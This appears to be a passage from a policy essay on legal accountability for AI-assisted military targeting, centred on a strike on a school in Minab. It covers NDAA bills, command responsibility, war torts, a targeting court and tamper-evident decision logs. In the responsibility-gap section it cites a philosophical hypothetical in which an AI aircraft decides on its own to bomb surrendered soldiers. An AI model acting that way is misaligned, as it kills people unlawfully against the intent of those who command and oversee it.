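- **Who signs.** The directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. Under section 1647, the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the defense secretary picks, could verify it after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy would have no formal role. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds the research post.
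- **Missile defense.** The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles. The Senate text exempts supervised systems that intercept urgent or massed attacks on anything, so Golden Dome's interceptors might escape both the review and the record-keeping rules.
- **Software that is not a weapon.** A list of exceptions includes systems "that are not weapon systems", a phrase carried over from the directive. Read literally, it could free Maven from the duty to keep records, even though another part of the section expressly covers targeting software. A court would probably try to give both parts some effect, but negotiators could avoid the problem by deleting the exception.
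- **Wartime.** Nothing in the section may be read as preventing the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a crisis, conflict or war.

The wartime clause also bears on the section's prohibitions, which cover the same three subjects as Slotkin's. Just Security considers the section's prohibitions stronger than hers because they have no waiver. But in a war, a lawyer could cite the clause to argue that reviews must not delay a new weapon, and the clause, unlike Slotkin's waiver, sets no error rate to meet. The clause is better read more narrowly, since a military can deploy a weapon quickly and still keep records of what it does.

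The tiers also use oddly different criteria for weapons and software. A weapon is in Level 2, and gets the full set of tests, if its failure would put human life or safety at moderate or high risk. Software is in Level 2 if it uses protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect the mission, and civilian deaths are not part of the criteria. Both definitions also assume that a system fails "to act as designed", and nobody has shown that Maven failed in that sense in Minab.

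The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to make sure all covered systems work under realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

Section 1653 would require the Pentagon to issue regulations within 180 days that keep every use of force under an "identifiable human chain of command" and make decisions attributable to commanders and operators. For weapons with AI functions, exercises would have to test for automation bias, and reviews after a strike would have to be able to identify the people who made the decisions. The Pentagon would also report to Congress on any gaps in accountability it found. This is the provision that most directly addresses the spread of decision-making, but the names would go to the military's own reviewers, and the section does not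 require the Pentagon to give them to Congress.

Two other sections of the Senate bill have attracted less attention. Section 1650 would make AI vendors cite the sources behind each text or image output. The drafters were worried about foreign propaganda, but a citation could also show an analyst that a recommendation rested on one old file. Section 1652 would require contractors to supply a detailed inventory of each AI product, including its training data and a history of who changed which component, when and why. In the warehouse example, that history might show who lowered the threshold for flagging a building. The Pentagon could demand an updated inventory within 48 hours.

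### House sections 1502 and 1524

The House bill leaves most of the details to the Pentagon. Jacobs championed two of its sections. Section 1502 would create a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and Section 1524 would order the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described what appears to be the same provision as Section 1524 under an earlier number, 1513.

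The revision would have to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influences" decisions about force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the provision expressly includes "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". ("Weaponeering" means choosing the weapon and how to aim it.) The provision covers an earlier part of the kill chain than the Senate text, whose list starts with validation and omits the work of finding and proposing targets, some of which Maven did in Iran.

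Just Security reports that the new directive would have to address human responsibility, auditing, testing, training and a person's ability to intervene. But the Pentagon would write the rules and could later weaken them, as long as it stayed within the broad categories Congress had set. The House version therefore covers more software than the Senate's, but its rules are weaker. A compromise could combine the House's broader scope with the Senate's record-keeping requirement, or the Senate's narrower scope with the House's weaker rules.

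### Where the 2027 bill stands

The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22. A procedural rule attached an unrelated, contentious elections bill to the text sent to the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate committee approved its own version 18 to 9 in June, but a floor vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on July 14, short of the 60 votes needed.

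Staff of the two Armed Services Committees have been negotiating a compromise, although the Senate has not passed a bill. Both bills will expire if Congress does not enact a compromise before January 3, 2027 (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout*, 2026). The main disputes are over Iran and the size of the defense budget, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine told reporters in November that he expected the NDAA and the defense spending bill to be settled together (Defense Daily's *Kaine*).

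Negotiators were still working in early December, and no compromise text was public, so it was unknown which of the AI provisions would survive. Such a delay is not unusual. Since the 1970s, presidents have signed the act an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, and December 5 was day 65. If the bill fails, Reed is in line to become chairman of the Senate committee and could bring back the framework he helped write.

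### What these provisions would have revealed about Minab

The table shows how each measure applies to the reported facts of the strike: Maven recommended the site, a commander approved it, and the record behind it was years out of date.

| Measure | Would it cover Maven's part in the strike? | What it would have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Laws in force | No. They concern autonomous weapons, the directive and nuclear launch | Nothing |
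| Schiff | Only if Maven counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon | A senior commander's name and a record |
| Kelly | Yes | A record, and perhaps a mention in a classified briefing |
| Gillibrand | Probably, as a high-consequence use | An audit trail, and notice to Congress that the military had such software |
| Coons and Reed | Probably, in the form the Senate committee adopted | See section 1647 |
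| Slotkin | No. A person approved the target | Nothing |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Yes, if the software generated the target | A second source, possibly the same outdated file |
| Senate section 1647 | Probably, unless the exception for non-weapons applies | A record, and perhaps an entry in the incident repository |
| Senate section 1653 | Yes, through its general rules on the use of force | Names, for the military's own review |
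| House section 1502 | Unclear. Old data may not count as an AI incident | Perhaps an incident report |
| House section 1524 | Yes. It mentions target development | Whatever records the new directive required |

The name of the person who approved the strike would have added the least, since the military presumably already knows it and has chosen not to tell the public. A record of the decision could have settled questions that are still open nine months later, such as whether anyone opened a recent satellite image, what Maven displayed about the age of its information, and how long the commander considered the target. In March, House Democrats asked about Maven's role, and the Pentagon could have answered them in a day if it had a good log.

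Congress would still have had to obtain the log. The provisions in the Senate's text would not require the Pentagon to notify Congress within days that an AI-assisted strike had gone wrong, whereas it must report sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. The incident repository would stay inside the Pentagon.

Most of these measures would not have caught the original mistake either. They regulate weapons, software and the people who use them, but the error began in an intelligence database and went uncorrected because an analyst's note was in a different system. Just Security criticized the Senate bills for saying little about the early stages of targeting, where AI can introduce errors before anyone considers an attack. It also found that none systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm specific to AI or addresses the speed of a campaign. The monitoring group Airwars counted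 17,000 American and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day.

Enforcement is another weakness. Congress can withhold money until the Pentagon provides what it asks for. The Senate bill, for example, would limit the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress receives a briefing on a laboratory project. Sections 1647 and 1653 have no comparable penalty for a missing record or a late report.

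### Can Congress restrict how a president uses a weapon?

Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, but it is less settled whether it can let the president have one and then limit how he uses it. The clearest test is a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, such as the 2023 proposal that Deeks and Waxman examined. It would have barred federal money for using an autonomous system, without meaningful human control, to launch a nuclear weapon or choose its targets, even after an enemy had struck first.

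A president could argue that the commander in chief decides tactics, and could cite *Fleming v. Page* (1850), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the president may employ the forces "in the manner he may deem most effectual". Supporters of the ban would answer that Congress was setting general policy on a type of weapon, not directing a battle. They could add that if Congress may deny the president the weapon altogether, it should be able to attach conditions when it provides the weapon. They could also cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear weapons in the custody of a civilian commission until the president ordered their transfer.

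Deeks and Waxman think that claims of exclusive presidential power over tactics are often overstated, but Congress has little direct precedent to support it. They found only one law that restricted a president's use of an existing weapon, the anti-personnel mine, and Congress repealed the law before it changed what the military did.

The executive also claims the right to choose who carries out a military task. In 1996, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote that the president alone selects the people who exercise operational command. Deeks and Waxman note that the same logic might let a president select a machine. A supporter of the ban could reply that the ban protects the president's authority by preventing a machine from making the decision. The office conceded in 1981 that Congress can forbid a president to delegate a power granted by statute. Congress would have a weaker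 case if the president were using constitutional power to defend the country from an attack.

The strongest ban would prohibit spending on the development of an automatic launch system, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to create and equip the armed forces. It would also avoid a practical problem. Even if a president could lawfully override a ban on use in an extreme emergency, engineers could hardly build a system that launched by itself only in that emergency. Section 1647 is more vulnerable because it forbids the Pentagon to *use* AI for the decision to launch. It also does not cover AI that picks the targets for a nuclear strike, which Gillibrand would ban. A president could therefore make the final decision personally but still choose from a list that software had drawn up, much as the commander did in Minab.

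By the same reasoning, rules on testing, training and record-keeping are probably the safest of the other proposals, because they leave the president free to decide whom to attack and when, and they fit Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces. Schiff's proposal for a designated commander is more open to challenge. His bill would give a commissioned officer "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force, and neither the president nor the defense secretary is a commissioned officer. The executive would surely object that Congress had placed an officer's judgment above the president's. The bill could also make that officer responsible for a strike the president had personally ordered.

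A court may never decide any of this. Deeks and Waxman suggested that a president could put off the dispute by signing an NDAA that contained such a ban, adding a statement that he would apply it only in ways consistent with his powers as commander in chief, and announcing that he had no plans for automatic launches.

### The case for flexibility

The administration wants the directive updated now and reviewed every year, with good reason. The 2023 text suits drones and missiles better than targeting software, as CSIS argued. The military is also reorganizing around autonomy. On December 3, the Pentagon set out a plan to establish a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although support for it in the NDAA looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

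A detailed statute could become outdated in the same way, or be wrong from the start. Under Schiff's bill, an uncrewed weapon that lost contact with its operators could attack only targets they had already selected. That rule is sensible near a city, but in a naval war in which the enemy jammed every radio link, it would keep autonomous boats from attacking new targets in the conditions that make autonomy useful.

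The Senate committee accepted much of this argument. It qualified several duties with the words "when appropriate given system design" and described the whole section as a temporary measure until the technology needs less direct oversight. It set no end date and no test for when the technology would reach that point.

The need for flexibility is a much better argument against fixed limits on what a weapon may do than against keeping records. A log of the software's recommendations and the operator's responses does not delay a launch or rule out a target, though the military would have to protect the log from enemy hackers. Rapid technical change is not a decisive objection to legislation, because Congress passes a defense act every year and could revise the rules about as often as Trump has told the Pentagon to review them.

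## Proposals that do not depend on finding one decision-maker

The bills before Congress that would name a responsible commander, or record who did what, rest on the assumption that someone in the kill chain deserves the blame. But some philosophers and lawyers argue that an autonomous weapon could do something that looks like a war crime even if everyone who built, bought and launched it behaved properly. In that case, even a better investigation would find no one to blame.

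Other remedies would work whether or not the doubters are right. The state could pay victims without proof of anyone's fault, a special court could review targets or targeting rules, software could keep records that investigators can replay, and more people could be allowed to inspect the system.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by learning machines whose behavior their makers and users can no longer predict. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked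 who should face the charge when an AI does it.

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. A machine that learns will also make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thought that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commanding officer.** An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place, but a shell does not choose its target. The more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer.
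- **The machine.** Punishment requires an offender who can suffer in a way that other people take seriously. Sparrow saw no prospect of such a machine.

He compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but do not understand enough to bear the blame. He concluded that using them would be unethical, because an army owes it to its enemies that someone answers for each death, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

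Sparrow accepted that the weapons of 2007 were still like artillery, so his main example concerns machines with far more independence. Nothing in the public record suggests that Maven had reasons of its own for recommending the school in Minab. Sparrow also described a case much closer to how officers use Maven, in which a fighter pilot fires at an icon because a computer has labeled it hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on a judgment that he cannot check.

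### What a commander must have known

Command responsibility punishes superiors for crimes they neither committed nor ordered, but it may not close the gap. International courts have set different standards for what a commander must have known.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a commander "had reason to know" of subordinates' crimes. The trial judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat commander in Bosnia, read this as "should have known", but the appeals judges reversed them in 2004. As Malik and colleagues explain, the appeals judges rejected negligence as a basis for liability and required that information actually available to the commander put him on notice of offenses. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, is stricter because it also covers a military commander who "should have known" in the circumstances. The United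 States has not joined it.

Suppose operators under a colonel's command release an autonomous weapon near a hospital, it attacks ambulances, and the colonel does nothing before or after.

| What the operators and the colonel knew | "Had reason to know" (Blaškić appeal) | "Should have known" (Rome Statute) |
|---|---|---|
| The operators knew it would attack ambulances, and the colonel had received a report of earlier attacks like this | Probably liable | Probably liable |
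| The operators knew, but no warning reached the colonel, who never asked for the reports a competent commander would read | Not liable | Possibly liable |
| The operators had no idea the weapon would attack ambulances | Not liable | Not liable |

The tougher standard makes no difference in the last case because both standards require a crime by a subordinate. The operators committed no crime, and a weapon cannot commit one. For this reason, Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that command responsibility "would never be available" for the acts of fully autonomous weapons.

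Even if a court treated the weapon as a subordinate, it would have to decide what counts as a warning to the commander. One robot's mistake might put a commander on notice about that robot only, or about every robot running the same software. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argues that general unpredictability cannot be enough. If it were, commanders would always be on notice that their troops might commit crimes, because human soldiers are unpredictable too.

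In Minab, the 2019 note about the school was in a separate system, so it probably was not "available" to the officer who approved the strike. A "should have known" standard would let a prosecutor ask why nobody compared old and new images. But if the planners honestly trusted the record, they may have committed no crime for which a superior could be held responsible.

### The decision to field the weapon

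A common reply is that someone chose to use an unpredictable weapon and can answer for that choice. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) holds that there are "no killer robots, just us". *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a legal version of the argument, mainly with companies in mind. In negligence law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. The paper argues that an AI agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk, and that whoever deploys the agent cannot use its unpredictability as an excuse.

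This reply works better for compensation and political responsibility than for criminal law. Crootof agrees that prosecutors could charge someone who recklessly sent a weapon into a city if the weapon could not distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. But they would have to prove that person's state of mind, which Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes as especially difficult when the harm came from machine learning, a misread sensor or a malfunction.

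If tests show that a weapon attacks a civilian vehicle once in 10,000 engagements, a general who approves 20,000 engagements should expect about two such attacks. Approving the engagements may still be reasonable, just as using a missile that occasionally fails can be. The general owes Congress an explanation of the policy but has not necessarily committed a crime.

Some philosophers propose letting a senior person accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Senator Schiff's "designated commander" is similar. Such a promise could justify a resignation but would be a poor reason to imprison someone.

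Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that people in this debate often talk past one another because they do not state their assumptions about responsibility. Sparrow was asking whom it would be fair to punish, but Congress can demand an explanation from an official who deserves no punishment.

### Do human soldiers leave fewer gaps?

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his fear and anger. Heller, a law professor who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, cites decades of psychological research showing that real people do none of this reliably, least of all in combat.

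Heller adds that human errors leave the same gap. A soldier who kills a child because he honestly mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade has not committed a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. A bombardier has not committed one either if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a neighborhood. In his view, the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they make more of these unpunishable errors than soldiers do.

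Heller also thinks that involving many people can make it easier to hold someone responsible. If a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones, the officer who activated it may not have known it would, but the programmer who tested it may have. In the case of Naser Orić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander can be convicted even if prosecutors do not name the perpetrators, provided they show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit he controlled.

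The human errors behind Flight 655 and the Minab strike support Heller's case, but there is little public data comparing the error rates of machines and people. Heller also says less about scale, which is the larger concern with Lavender.

Heller expects that machines will eventually follow the law of war better than people do, though he concedes that this is not guaranteed. He is more persuaded by the objection that the weapons make it easier for democracies to go to war by sparing soldiers' lives, but he notes that this is true of most modern weapons.

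### War torts

In 2016, Crootof proposed a system of "war torts" for autonomous weapons that would not require finding a guilty person. If such a weapon seriously violated the law of war, the state that fielded it would pay, even if nobody had been careless. The proposal is modeled on tort law, which makes people pay for harm without treating them as criminals. Modern tort law grew out of the machine accidents of the Industrial Revolution.

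Part of the legal basis already exists. A state must make full reparation for the unlawful acts of its armed forces, and Malik and colleagues point out that this applies no matter who or what in those forces carried out the act. According to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), United Nations work on autonomous weapons has reaffirmed that the state remains responsible for the AI it deploys.

Crootof prefers liability without fault for two reasons. First, it may be nearly impossible to prove that a particular designer or operator was careless. Second, a state that pays only for carelessness can avoid paying by taking the standard precautions, however often it uses the weapon. If it must pay even when it was careful, it has a reason to use the weapon less often as well as more carefully.

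The 2016 version would have done little for the victims at Minab, because it covers autonomous weapons and a person approved that strike. It also requires a violation of the law of war, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, a second article with the same main title, removed both limits. States would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts, so a family would not have to prove anything about the software. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, considered which institutions could handle the claims, including an international tribunal, a claims commission, a victims' fund and domestic courts.

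The closest precedent is Flight 655. The United States offered to compensate the families within days and eventually paid, but it never admitted fault. Crootof infers that states may resist moral blame more than paying. She writes that Aegis mislabeled the airliner as an F-14, while the Pentagon's investigation found that crew members did. This difference would not affect a claim under her system. The United States also paid about $32 million to injured civilians and the families of the dead in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Many such payments are voluntary, so families cannot insist on them.

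The law of war permits an attack on an arms depot that kills a neighbor, if the expected harm is not excessive. Crootof's broader system would treat that death as both lawful and a wrong that requires compensation. She defends this by comparing it to domestic law, under which a person may lawfully keep a dog or build a reservoir and still have to pay for the damage it causes. The main objection, from the law professor Haim Abraham in *Frameworks for Accountability* (2023), is that in war, unlike in peacetime, injuring people without their consent is part of the purpose. He would compensate only unlawful losses and leave the claims to states.

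But Abraham accepts that running a no-fault administrative scheme alongside fault-based claims would ease some of his concerns. That is probably the better design, because a fund can pay a family without a finding that anyone did wrong.

Governments also fear that liability would make troops too cautious. *Tort Liability, Combatant Activities, and the Question of Overdeterrence*, another article by Abraham, traces this fear to the idea that officials, unlike private individuals, bear the risks of their work without enjoying its benefits. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that such policy concerns do not justify near-total immunity. If the Treasury pays, a captain has little to fear. Liability seems more likely to deter too little, because at $250,000 for each death, the 156 deaths counted by Minab's prosecutor would cost $39 million, a small sum for a government at war.

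Under a war torts system, a judge would decide whether an American weapon killed a particular person, which is a question courts can answer. Congress would also get a running total of the compensation owed for civilian deaths. The speed of a campaign would not matter, since claims come afterwards. Secrecy would still be a problem for someone like Kareem, who could not show who had fired at him, unless the fund accepted plausible claims that the military did not rebut.

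A hostile executive could be a greater obstacle to compensation. The United States is immune from most such suits in its own courts and does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Congress would have to waive the immunity and provide the money, probably over a veto. Even then, the families could be paid without learning why the military had attacked a school.

### A special court

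In 2013, as American judges were dismissing lawsuits over drone strikes, several senators raised the idea of a special court for such strikes. The model was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges consider government surveillance requests in secret. According to Patel, the government needs that court's permission to watch certain individuals. For a larger program aimed at foreigners abroad, which covered nearly 300,000 people in 2024, the court periodically reviews the ground rules but does not approve each target.

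Having a judge approve each target would work for a short kill list. The judge would see the intelligence before the strike, which al-Aulaqi's father could not arrange. This approach would work much less well for Maven. At ten minutes each, the 1,000 targets from the first day in Iran would take 167 hours to review, or about 15 hours for each of 11 judges. The judges could finish in two days, but they would be reading the same files as the planners. A judge whose file described the school as part of a naval base would probably have approved the strike too.

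Reviewing the ground rules makes more sense for software. Judges could examine the threshold for flagging a building, the error rate in tests, the maximum age of the intelligence and the checks a person must make. Deeks expects the surveillance court to demand training data and error rates when agencies rely on AI. Patel doubts it would do so unprompted and wants Congress to require the disclosures. Congress would need to do the same for a targeting court.

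Congress could also create a court to review strikes afterwards. The court could let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence and argue for the family, which Kareem asked for and did not get. The 2006 Israeli judgment is the closest precedent for such review.

The main objection to approval in advance is that judges would hear only the government's side, as the surveillance court did when the NSA misdescribed its phone-records program. A targeting court could lend its authority to killings it did not really control. Approval in advance also raises a constitutional problem, because federal courts decide disputes between parties, and the target of a planned strike cannot appear. The president would add that approving attacks is the commander in chief's job. Review after a strike avoids the one-sided hearing and reduces the constitutional problem.

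Such a court could work despite secrecy because it would be designed to handle classified evidence. Congress could also require officials to consider the court's important opinions for declassification, as it did with the surveillance court. Decisions would be made too fast for the court to approve each target, but it could still review the rules and past strikes. If only the government could bring cases, however, an uncooperative president could leave the court with none to hear. It would be harder for a president to avoid review if families had a right to file claims.

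### Records designed for reconstruction

Several bills would require records of AI-assisted strikes, but they leave much of the content to the Pentagon. The details matter, because even the Aegis tapes could not show what the captain of the *Vincennes* had looked at. To reconstruct the decision in Minab, an investigator would need at least:

- the date and source of each piece of intelligence, and when someone last checked it
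- the version of the software and its settings at the time
- what each reviewer's screen displayed, what the reviewer opened, and for how long
- who changed, approved or rejected the recommendation
- which automatic checks the software ran, and which it did not

If the military kept the software and its inputs, investigators could rerun the recommendation with different inputs, a test they could not perform using officers' memories alone. They might correct the label from "naval facility" to "school", or add a recent satellite image, and see whether the site still appeared on the list. They would have to repeat the test many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

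The military could also make the log hard to alter without detection. Each entry would carry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry would change every fingerprint after it. The Pentagon could send the latest fingerprint to the Government Accountability Office every day without revealing secrets. Years later, a committee could use those fingerprints to check that it had received the original log. This would expose later tampering, but not an entry that was false from the start.

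Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious design. A register would tie every AI system to an identified legal person, and software would check the system's actions against legal rules as they happened. The defense version includes an accountable officer and a mission plan written as machine-readable rules. The work they list as still to do includes a formal specification, a threat analysis and testing in practice.

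The main objection is that a record of events may not explain them. Crootof warns against the idea that investigators can settle responsibility by "looking at the code", because teams write millions of lines and no single programmer knows the whole program. A log also cannot show whether an officer was thinking while a page was open, and staff might learn to click through the required screens. The log might also make it easy to blame the junior analyst whose name appears last, unless it recorded how much time commanders had allowed for each target.

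Even so, such records would give judges and legislators evidence that often does not exist now. The software can write the record as it works, so speed is not an obstacle. The records could be withheld because of secrecy and an uncooperative executive, but they would survive until someone obtained them by subpoena or a new administration released them.

### More people who can look inside

Deeks doubts that any single institution can open the double black box. In her Just Security essay, she proposes strengthening several at once, including a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent technical staff. Most of her proposals have precedents, which also show the proposals' limits.

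| Who would look | What they could add | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff for Congress | Read test results and question engineers | The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995 | Congress stopped funding that office |
| Inspectors general | Examine classified files from inside an agency | The 2026 review of the Pentagon's civilian-harm program | Presidents can dismiss them, and officials can reject their advice |
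| Executive lawyers | Question the data and the tool before anyone uses it | Legal reviews of new weapons | A president can overrule them, as Obama did over Libya |
| Whistleblowers | Reveal what official accounts leave out | The officials who described the Minab inquiry to Bloomberg | They risk their careers, and outsiders may be unable to check their accounts |
| Allies | Withhold help that the United States needs | The German litigation over Ramstein | They may prefer good relations with Washington |

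Deeks also wants a law modeled on the covert-action statute. It would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI in national security, according to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), a report on one of Deeks's lectures. Congress would then know who had approved a system, though not who had approved each strike. Deeks argues that legislators can agree on procedures like this more easily than on what the military may do.

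Patel's main objection is that members of Congress may not understand the information they receive, and that agencies may fill their public explanations with boilerplate. She proposes that Congress set minimum staffing levels for the agencies' internal watchdogs and let them report directly to committees. She also supports an independent expert board with access to classified information. Without such staff, the 72-hour notice that Malik and colleagues propose for cyber weapons might go to people who could not tell a good assessment from a bad one.

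These people could help legislators ask better questions and provide judges with witnesses who understand the system. Most can handle classified information, and they can examine software months before a fast campaign begins. An uncooperative president has the most power over the lawyers and inspectors general, because they work in the executive branch. Congress's staff and foreign allies are harder for the president to dismiss, but the president can still deny them information.

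### Means or will?

A skeptic would say that these proposals matter little because Congress has the means to act but lacks the will. It knew the administration's reasoning on Libya and voted repeatedly on Iran, but stopped neither campaign.

Malik and colleagues cite a theory from the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz that helps to explain this. Legislators can search for problems themselves, like police on patrol, or wait for others to report them, like someone pulling a fire alarm. Patrols take time and rarely win votes, so legislators prefer alarms. Reading test reports and targeting logs is patrol work. People harmed by a strike abroad are badly placed to raise an alarm because they cannot vote in American elections and often cannot prove who attacked them.

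Deeks predicted in the spring of 2026 that Congress would continue to take small steps unless there was a major crisis. Minab looks like such a crisis, yet the response so far supports the skeptics. By early December, Minab had led to letters, hearings and draft provisions, but no new law or published investigation.

"Congress" is too broad a description. The House Democrats who asked about Maven in March wanted an answer, but as the minority they could not compel one.

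Whether a remedy depends on members' continued interest affects whether it is worth passing. A new committee would need members willing to use it after every strike. A compensation fund, an automatic log or a court where families could bring claims would need a majority vote only once and could keep operating after most members had lost interest.
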